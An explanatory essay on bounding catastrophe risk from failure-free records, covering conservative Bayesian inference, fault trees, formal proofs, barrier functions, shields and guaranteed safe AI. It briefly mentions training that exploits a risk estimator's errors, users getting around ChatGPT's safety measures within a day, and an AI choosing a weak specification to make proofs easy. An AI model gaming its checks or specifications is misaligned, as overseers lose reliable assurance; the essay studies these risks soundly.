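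Training can also exploit the estimator's mistakes. If the estimator assumes that the 20 features are independent, the estimated risk could stay at $10^{-40}$ while a shared cause raised the real risk to $10^{-7}$. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would monitor training for new structure, use it to update the estimator's advice, and then train the network against the improved estimate. This would prevent the error only if the update detected the shared cause as it formed, and ARC does not yet have a general method for doing that.

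## Structural priors that turn a failure-free record into a bound

ARC does not yet have an estimator for trained networks, so the warehouse company has to combine its clean record with other knowledge. A structural prior connects the cases in the record with cases outside it by assuming something about how the system or the world is built. The company might assume that the robot's behaviour changes smoothly, that a catastrophe requires several separate safeguards to fail, or that the robot may have no dangerous fault. Any of these assumptions lets the company calculate a bound, but a clean record can't show that the assumption is true.

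### Smooth behaviour

Suppose the robot's stopping distance depends on its load, and the engineers know from the brakes' design that each extra kilogram adds at most 1 millimetre. They run eleven tests, with loads from 0 to 1,000 kilograms at intervals of 100. Every load in that range is within 50 kilograms of a tested one, so none can need more than 5 centimetres beyond the longest distance measured.

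In general, suppose the cost $c$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between situations, and every situation lies within a distance $r$ of some tested situation $x_i$. Then for every situation $x$,

$$c(x) \le \max_i c(x_i) + Kr .$$

The bound is useful only if $Kr$ is small. Catastrophes make that difficult because the cost jumps on contact. If the cost can rise by 1,000,000 over a distance of 0.01, $K$ is at least 100 million, and the bound is useless unless the tests are extremely close together. The rule works better when engineers apply it to a quantity that changes gradually, such as the robot's clearance from the racks.

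Even then, the number of tests needed grows very quickly with the number of features that matter. Suppose ten features, such as load, speed and floor friction, each run from 0 to 1. As in the speed-limit example, a grid with ten values per feature needs $10^{10}$ tests, which would take 317 years at one per second. The largest distance from any situation to its nearest test would still be 0.16. If the smallest clearance in the tests is 0.5 metres and clearance changes by at most 1 metre per unit of distance, the robot always stays at least 0.34 metres from the racks. With 100,000 episodes, the company can test only three values per feature. The largest distance is then 0.53, and the bound no longer rules out a collision.

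Since no finite set of tests can establish smoothness, $K$ has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the brakes. It is harder to justify a value of $K$ for software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that continuity assumptions can't be used to validate software, because specific and non-obvious combinations of events cause its failures. A program that handles one number correctly may fail on a smaller one, unlike a bridge, which will hold 20 tonnes if it holds 40. Many neural networks are continuous, but this helps little if the slope can be enormous. If each of 20 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the whole network can magnify it about a million times.

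### Several safeguards

Engineers often estimate the probability of a rare accident from the rates of more common events that lead to it. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose the robot can injure someone only if its person detector, speed limiter and emergency brake all fail in the same episode. If each fails in one episode in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the probability of an injury is

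$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9} .$$

The company can measure each factor, because in 100,000 episodes each safeguard would fail about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 20%. Demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ directly would take 3 billion episodes without a failure.

Now suppose that a drop in battery voltage disables all three safeguards in one episode in 100,000. The probability of an injury becomes

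$$10^{-9} + 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-5} ,$$

which is 10,000 times the original estimate. Over 10 million episodes, the company would expect 100 injuries instead of 0.01. The voltage drop would raise each safeguard's failure rate by only 1%, far too little to notice, and more than a third of 100,000-episode records would contain no such drop.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any part. Suppose low sun affects 1% of episodes, and each safeguard then fails a tenth of the time, independently of the others. If they never fail in other conditions, each still has an average failure rate of one in 1,000. But all three fail together with probability

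$$0.01 \times 0.1^3 = 10^{-5} ,$$

the same as with the voltage drop. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written versions of a program fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is difficult and that the other version is more likely to fail too.

As with those programs, a clean record is poor evidence of independence. The company can make independence more plausible by giving the safeguards separate batteries and different kinds of sensor, but this addresses only the shared causes of failure that its engineers have thought of. Littlewood and Strigini also note that engineers often derive such a model from the design itself, so the model can omit the same things the design does.

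### A chance that the robot has no fault

Another approach is to consider the possibility that the robot can't cause a catastrophe at all. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives an early formal account of this kind of argument, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines it with a failure-free record.

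Let $\theta$ be the company's confidence, before it sees the record, that the robot has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If there is a fault, let $q$ be the probability of a catastrophe in each episode. A fault-free robot always produces a clean record, while a faulty one does so over $n$ episodes with probability $(1-q)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving $m$ more episodes after $n$ clean ones is

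$$S = \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n}} .$$

The company doesn't know $q$, so it uses whichever value makes $S$ smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because the robot would almost certainly have failed already if $q$ were very large and would probably survive the next $m$ episodes too if $q$ were tiny. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the remaining belief over many values of $q$ can't make $S$ any smaller. For a given chance of passing the first $n$ episodes, a mixture of values has at least as good a chance of passing all $n+m$ as a single value does.

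For $m = n$ and $\theta = 0.9$, write $x = (1-q)^n$. Then

$$S = \frac{0.9 + 0.1x^2}{0.9 + 0.1x} ,$$

which is smallest at $x = \sqrt{90} - 9 \approx 0.487$, where $S$ is about 97.4%. With 100,000 clean episodes, this corresponds to a fault that causes about seven catastrophes per million episodes. A robot with that fault has roughly an even chance of a clean record, so the record lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 5%. The faulty robot then has roughly an even chance of a catastrophe in the next 100,000 episodes, so the overall risk is about 2.6%.

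The table gives the lowest possible chance of avoiding a catastrophe after 100,000 clean episodes.

| Starting confidence $\theta$ | Next 100,000 episodes | Next 1 million | Next 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The bound never falls below $\theta$, because a fault-free robot always survives. If $\theta$ is zero, $S$ is $(1-q)^m$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no useful bound. The planned deployment of 10 million episodes is 100 times as long as the record, and nearly all of the 90.5% comes from the starting belief. An observer with no such belief, in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, would put the chance of surviving the deployment at about 1% on the same record.

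The method also bounds expected harm if the largest loss is known. With $\theta = 0.9$, the average probability of a catastrophe in the next episode is at most about $0.04/n$. Over 10 million episodes, that means at most about four catastrophes on average, compared with 300 under the rule of three. If each catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000,000, they add at most about 0.4 to the average loss per episode.

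Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. The analyst therefore avoids choosing a full prior arbitrarily, a choice that earlier changed the estimate a hundredfold.

A prior can look cautious and still give an optimistic answer. Suppose the company keeps $\theta = 0.9$ but treats every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely if there is a fault. A faulty robot would then fail in half its episodes on average, which sounds pessimistic. But it would almost never produce 100,000 clean episodes, so the record seems to rule out a fault. The estimated risk for the next 100,000 episodes is about one in 1.8 million, while the worst-case method gives an upper bound of 2.6%.

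The worst prior also changes with the question. For the next 100,000 episodes, the worst fault causes about seven catastrophes per million episodes, but for the next 10 million it causes about 0.5 per million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore calls this conservatism relative rather than absolute. The paper extends the method to analysts who can give probabilities for several ranges of $q$. As the ranges get narrower, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

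A product's failure rate may change when it moves to a new use, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a fault-free product remains fault-free as long as the range of situations and the required responses stay the same. When the robot moves to the day shift, its clean night record may no longer count, but the 90% floor still holds if the original claim covered people in the aisles. If the engineers judged only whether the robot was safe in an empty warehouse, the floor no longer holds either.

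### Evidence for the starting confidence

Past projects could provide evidence for $\theta$. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its $k$ previous uses. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2} .$$

Eight fault-free robots from the same team would therefore support a $\theta$ of 90% for the ninth. But the ninth has to resemble the others, and the company can't be certain that the first eight were fault-free just because nobody has found a fault. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describes a related difficulty with safety standards. Critical software should already be so good that later checks find no faults and it doesn't fail in operation, so researchers can't judge a standard by how much it reduces faults or failures.

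Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing perfection with a failure probability too small to matter over the period in question. The company might be 90% confident that this probability is at most $10^{-9}$ per episode. If that bound holds, the risk of failure over 10 million episodes is at most 1%. Such a bound is more believable for a neural network than perfection, but it still needs evidence besides the clean record. A formal proof can sometimes provide that evidence.

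High confidence is also hard to reach when an argument has many steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which looks at structured arguments that an advanced AI system is safe, shows how quickly confidence falls as doubts about separate claims accumulate. One of its two methods adds up these doubts, so an argument with ten necessary claims would need 99% confidence in each to support 90% overall.

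Careful organisations have badly misjudged safety before. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite early Space Shuttle software that had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further examples.

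### Driverless cars and staged deployment

Zhao, Robu and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) to recalculate Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, again for 95% confidence. Because no car can be perfect, their version defines $\theta$ as the starting confidence that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers.

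The required distance is 69 million miles with $\theta = 0.9$ and 476 million with $\theta = 0.1$. These figures assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the target is only just worse than a human driver and so is as hard as possible to detect. The road test has to raise the odds that the car has met its target to 19 to 1. With $\theta = 0.9$, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to about double, but with $\theta = 0.1$ they start at 1 to 9 and have to increase 171-fold. The saving over Kalra and Paddock's figure therefore depends on being sure that the car is very safe before the road test begins.

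Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than a neural network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds that the starting value should reflect how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults.

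Bishop and colleagues use the possible-perfection bound to decide how quickly to expand a fleet. Their "confidence bootstrapping", which is unrelated to statistical resampling, uses each period of safe operation to justify a longer one. If a company has a $\theta$ of 92% and wants at least a 95% chance of no accident in the next stage, it can plan to operate five times as much as it already has. The warehouse company could follow its 100,000 clean episodes with 500,000 more, then 3 million, then 18 million, provided no catastrophe occurred. If $\theta$ should have been 50%, the guaranteed chance of no accident in each stage would be only 65%.

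A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. After one year without a failure, a fleet of constant size could run for five more years at the same level of confidence. A fleet that has grown linearly from zero and keeps growing at that rate would use up its allowance in about a year and a half.

Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of a self-driving truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and the vehicle rarely changes. For cars on public roads, they recommend this version only for early operation, because the software is complex and developers keep updating it. Even one accident invalidates the argument, since it proves that the system was not fault-free. They think it is reasonable to abandon the argument after an accident so early in a system's life.

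In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman rejects the approach, arguing that it exposes other road users to undue risk, even with a claim that the car is "probably perfect". The objection is strong when the people at risk haven't agreed to take part. A $\theta$ of 92% still leaves an 8% chance that the car is faulty, and the public would discover the fault through an accident. Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the wider safety argument rather than on miles driven.

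### Coarse records and related tests

The worst-case method is cautious only about the prior, so it can still mislead if the data leave out something important. Salako and Muhammad showed this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), using a safety monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car's planned movement. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. A detailed log records which error occurred, while a coarse log records only that there was an error.

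With no errors, both logs give the same worst-case confidence, but the results differ after the first error. In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions, then a single error. With the detailed log, it needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence that its error rate was low enough. With the coarse log, it appeared to need only about a thousandth as many.

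This happens because a good monitor might make one kind of error far less often than the other. Suppose that, for all the analyst knows, every good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but practically never misses a danger. If the detailed log shows a missed danger, the monitor is probably not a good one. In the coarse log, the same error could be a needless intervention, so the monitor still looks good. Unless the analyst sets a minimum rate for each kind of error, one error of known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and later successes cannot raise it, however many there are. Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest result.

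Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may not be independent, a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence in the software. Suppose an acceptable monitor makes an error once in 10,000 decisions at random, while an unacceptable one always fails in fog. Over a million decisions, the acceptable monitor will almost certainly make an error, but the unacceptable one will make none if the weather stays clear. A perfect record of that length is therefore evidence that the monitor is the unacceptable one. A fault-free monitor would pass in any weather, so a clean record never lowers the probability that the monitor is fault-free.

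### Generalization as an unstated prior

When the company trusts its robot in a situation it has never tested, it also relies on a structural prior, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet or a person is present, describe every situation. There are 1,048,576 possible situations, and 100,000 episodes cover fewer than a tenth of them. In each of the others, the robot could be safe or unsafe, so at least $2^{948{,}576}$ patterns of behaviour fit the same clean record.

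Engineers expect the trained network to follow one of the sensible patterns because networks often generalize well. The choice of architecture, training method and data acts as a prior by making some patterns much more likely than others. But nobody has stated a $K$ that limits how fast the network's behaviour can change, or a $\theta$ for the chance that it is safe everywhere. Good results on new examples of familiar situations support the engineers' assumption only for situations like those. The assumption can fail even when the kind of task stays the same, as it did for the agents that learned to avoid lava on their training grids and then walked into it on new ones.

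The company could test this prior in a simulator. It could leave one kind of hazard, such as low sun, out of the training data, retrain the robot and see whether it copes with that hazard. If the robot passed this test for eight different hazards, the formula for past successes would give a 90% chance that it could handle a ninth, provided the ninth was similar. But the company can only leave out hazards it already knows about, so these tests provide little evidence about unknown ones.

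## Formal models and proofs of safety

A mathematical proof can supply some of the starting confidence that a robot has no dangerous fault. Unlike a test, which covers only the situation that somebody runs, a proof can cover every situation in a model, including infinitely many that nobody has tried. Engineers first write a formal model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave, and a specification of what must never happen. They then prove that nothing the model allows can violate the specification.

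Many of these proofs use induction. Engineers choose a set of states that contains no failures and show that the system starts inside it. They then show that no step from a state in the set leads outside it. In the model, the system therefore never fails, however long it runs.

### A braking rule

Suppose a car drives toward a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. The safety margin is the gap $g$ to the obstacle minus that distance:

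$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

The controller brakes fully as soon as $h$ falls to zero. From then on, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{dg}{dt} - \frac{v}{a}\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{a}(-a) = 0 .$$

The margin therefore stays at zero until the car stops, and the car never drives into the obstacle. This holds for every speed and every starting gap of at least $v^2/2a$.

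With $a = 8$ metres per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres. On ice with $a = 3$, it needs 67 metres. If it starts braking at 25 metres, it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 25} \approx 16 \text{ metres per second.}$$

The proof is still correct, but it is about a car that brakes at 8, and on ice this car doesn't.

The engineers could instead prove the rule for every value of $a$ from 3 to 8. The car would then be safe on this ice, but if it couldn't tell ice from dry road, it would have to keep 67 metres away everywhere. The proof still wouldn't cover a surface with $a = 1$, where the car would need 200 metres. The model also leaves out delay. If the controller checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres before it reacts, so it needs 27 metres even on a dry road.

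### Checking every reachable state

Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a model can reach from a given set of starting states. If none of them is a failure, the model is safe. Suppose the car starts braking at a speed between 19 and 20 metres per second, with a gap between 30 and 31 metres. At $a = 8$, it stops after 22.6 to 25 metres, so the final gap is between 5 and 8.4 metres for all of the infinitely many starting states in those ranges.

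For complicated systems, the exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so engineers use a larger, simpler set that contains it. The larger set includes every collision that the model allows, but it may also include collisions that can't happen. Engineers can also work backward from the collisions to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable. For the car, these are the states with a gap below $v^2/2a$. In either direction, the amount of computation can grow very quickly with the number of variables, as the number of tests in a grid does.

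### Barrier functions

A barrier function lets engineers prove safety without calculating the reachable states. It is a safety margin $h(x)$, together with a proof that the margin never falls below zero. In the standard definition, given in *Constrained Control of PDE Traffic Flow via Spatial Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the safe set contains every state $x$ with $h(x) \ge 0$, and it is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

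The critical states are those on the boundary, where $h$ is zero. As *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains, a safe controller must not let the system leave the set from there. A common way to ensure this is to limit how fast the margin can shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, and $a = 8$, the condition becomes

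$$u \le 8\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right) .$$

The table gives the limit at 20 metres per second with $\gamma = 1$ per second.

| Gap (m) | Margin $h$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

Engineers can use this condition as a safety filter, which changes a controller's command only when it exceeds the limit. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof depends only on the filter and the model of the car.

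The filter still needs accurate measurements. If the camera reads a gap of 25 metres as 35, the filter will accept half-strength braking when the car needs full braking. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) warns that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set. The 2025 traffic paper adds that a suitable controller will bring the system back. This helps when a car has come slightly too close to an obstacle, but it cannot undo a collision.

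### Shields for learning agents

An agent that learns about danger only from failures has to fail a few times first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) avoids this with a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

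To build the shield, engineers treat safety as a game against an opponent who controls the environment. They start with the failure states and repeatedly add states from which the opponent can force a failure, until there are none left to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of these states.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car moves in steps and can change its speed by at most one square per step. It is moving at three squares per step and is five squares from the edge. If it brakes now, it moves two squares, then one, and stops with two squares left. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will have two squares left but need three to stop. The shield therefore blocks that action, although the car wouldn't go over the edge until two steps later.

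Engineers can build a shield from a coarse model of the environment, provided the model allows everything the real environment can do. A shield built on a model of an empty warehouse would permit moves that are dangerous when people are present. But a very permissive model can leave the agent with no useful action it can safely take. If the model allowed a car's brakes to fail at every step, the only safe choice would be to leave the car parked.

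### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers already use such methods for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they can describe well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending them to advanced AI. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
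- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification in the world model

They argue that testing alone can't give strong enough assurance. For example, OpenAI and others had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

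Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1 and automated searches for failures are at level 4, while level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics.

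Even a level-9 proof applies only to the world model, so the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The warehouse company's proof can rule out the battery fire only if somebody has included the fire in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the proof covers $n$ steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least

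$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

Suppose the warehouse robot takes 100 steps per episode, or a billion steps over its deployment. For a 95% guarantee, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. By the rule of three, the company would have to observe about 60 billion steps without a modelling error to support that figure, roughly 60 times as many as the whole deployment. It would need other reasons to trust the model, such as well-tested physics.

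One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is only partly convincing, because carrying out a plan requires predicting one course of events well, while a safety proof has to cover every possible one. People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. If that set includes somebody running out from behind any rack at any moment, the robot may hardly be able to move.

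Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so engineers can check them while the system runs. For driverless cars, they propose monitors that switch to a backup controller when an assumption fails. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can still stop if a monitor detects ice with $a = 3$ when the obstacle is 67 metres away. If braking at 25 metres is the first sign of ice, the car can't stop in time, because it can stop within that distance only from about 12 metres per second or less.

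### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

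The programme has changed since then. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that it had cancelled an £18 million strand of machine-learning research because Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, with targets that include software for containing AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices.

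Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out an updated plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, with the programme finishing at the end of 2027. She still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA attributes the changes to rapid AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so they aren't evidence that modelling the physical world has failed. But they do mean that the programme's first large demonstrations will provide little evidence about robots working among people.

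### Proofs are getting cheaper

The main practical obstacle to formal verification has long been the labour it requires. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. But a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a crewed helicopter.

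AI has greatly reduced the work of finding proofs. Ammann reports that in 2026 the team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. They proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original data. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step.

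The checker can't verify that the specification is what people wanted or that the model is true. A "compression" program that left every file unchanged would also return the original data, so that theorem alone doesn't establish that the program compresses anything. Even if an AI could prove the braking rule in a second, the car would still need 67 metres to stop on ice, whatever stopping distance the model assumed.

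ARIA points out that proofs are harder for an AI to game than tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. But if the AI also writes the specification, it could make its task easier by choosing one that is too weak. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so people will have to examine both carefully. ARIA's programme is therefore developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

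### Bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence about what proofs miss comes from bugs found in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service can survive if one fails. The researchers read the code, tested it under network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

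| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a whole request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true |

All 16 bugs came from false assumptions or from the boundary between verified and unverified parts. One of them crashed a server running code generated from Verdi's verified program. When another server was recovering and was more than 500,000 requests behind, the first server ran out of a type of memory that the proof didn't cover. A test with 100,000 requests would not have triggered this crash.

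The other specification bug concerned duplicate requests. IronFleet's code correctly ignored them, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch that protection off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider ignoring duplicates part of the property they had set out to prove.

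The proofs did deliver a correct protocol, the procedure by which the computers coordinate their copies. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol errors during more than eight months of work and found none, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems. They also found no bugs in the connecting layer of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. Three systems are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs. Still, their results suggest concentrating testing on the unverified parts and the specifications. The researchers built a set of tools that tests only these, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

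### A compiler whose verified core held up

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

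CompCert is a compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six errors in the unverified part that first reads the program. In one case, the compiled code returned 0 when the correct answer was 1. They also found two bugs involving a number too large for its field in a processor instruction. CompCert's model of the processor didn't include the size limit because its developers had assumed that a later tool would catch such errors. In this case, the tool did reject the code.

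Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in the middle stages of the compiler GCC, which optimise the program, and 75 in those of LLVM, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could find no wrong-code errors in any part of CompCert's development version. These results agreed with a proof that the optimiser was correct for every program, which random tests alone could not establish. CompCert's main developer responded to the earlier errors by extending the proof to some of the code that had caused them.

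### A secure handshake and an insecure network

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved years earlier that this handshake kept the key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides.

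The attack begins by blocking the device's reply to the third message. The access point sends the message again, and the device installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of each packet different. Two packets can then have the same keystream $k$, the sequence of bits that the device combines with a message to hide it. If the messages are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the encrypted packets are

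$$c_1 = m_1 \oplus k, \qquad c_2 = m_2 \oplus k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2 ,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who knows or guesses the first message can calculate the second without ever learning the key.

Both proved properties held during the KRACK attack. The key stayed secret, and the attacker couldn't impersonate either side in the handshake. The proof didn't cover when a device should install the key. Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, but not its combination with the handshake. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, argues that the original proofs were still useful because they showed where researchers no longer had to look for flaws. It also warns that claims like "we have proved this protocol secure" encourage readers to assume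 that a proof covers more than it does.

The WPA2 standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first formal model detailed enough to detect the attack and the first security argument for the repaired protocol. By then, the researchers knew their model had to include key installation.

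## Whether models and priors escape the unknown-unknowns problem or relocate it

The proofs about the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 were correct, but the KRACK attack exploited a step that they didn't model. Anyone who adds assumptions to a record that contains no catastrophes takes a similar risk. A fault tree, for instance, assigns no probability to an accident that nobody included in it. Critics therefore object that models and priors only move the unknown into the assumptions.

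### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument about its risk is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A) .$$

A risk assessment supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the assessment's own reasoning is right. The fault tree for the warehouse robot's three safeguards gave $10^{-9}$, and Ord and colleagues use the same figure in their example. They suppose that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe:

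$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6} .$$

The total is a thousand times the model's figure. A better model that gave $10^{-12}$ would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the second term.

Doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The same doubt would barely change a model's estimate of 10%.

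The weak point of the calculation is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, because Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. If it were $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-3}$, the total would be only $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The formula therefore moves the unknown too, into a guess about how likely $X$ is if the experts are wrong. It is still useful, because anyone who defends $10^{-9}$ has to explain why the second term is small.

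### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on $P(\neg A)$ in the error rates of other careful work. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures don't come from risk assessments, and many of the errors were probably harmless, but the figures still make a flaw rate below 1 in 1,000 hard to defend without special evidence.

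An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, is an example of a failed model. Its designers, experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high, predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

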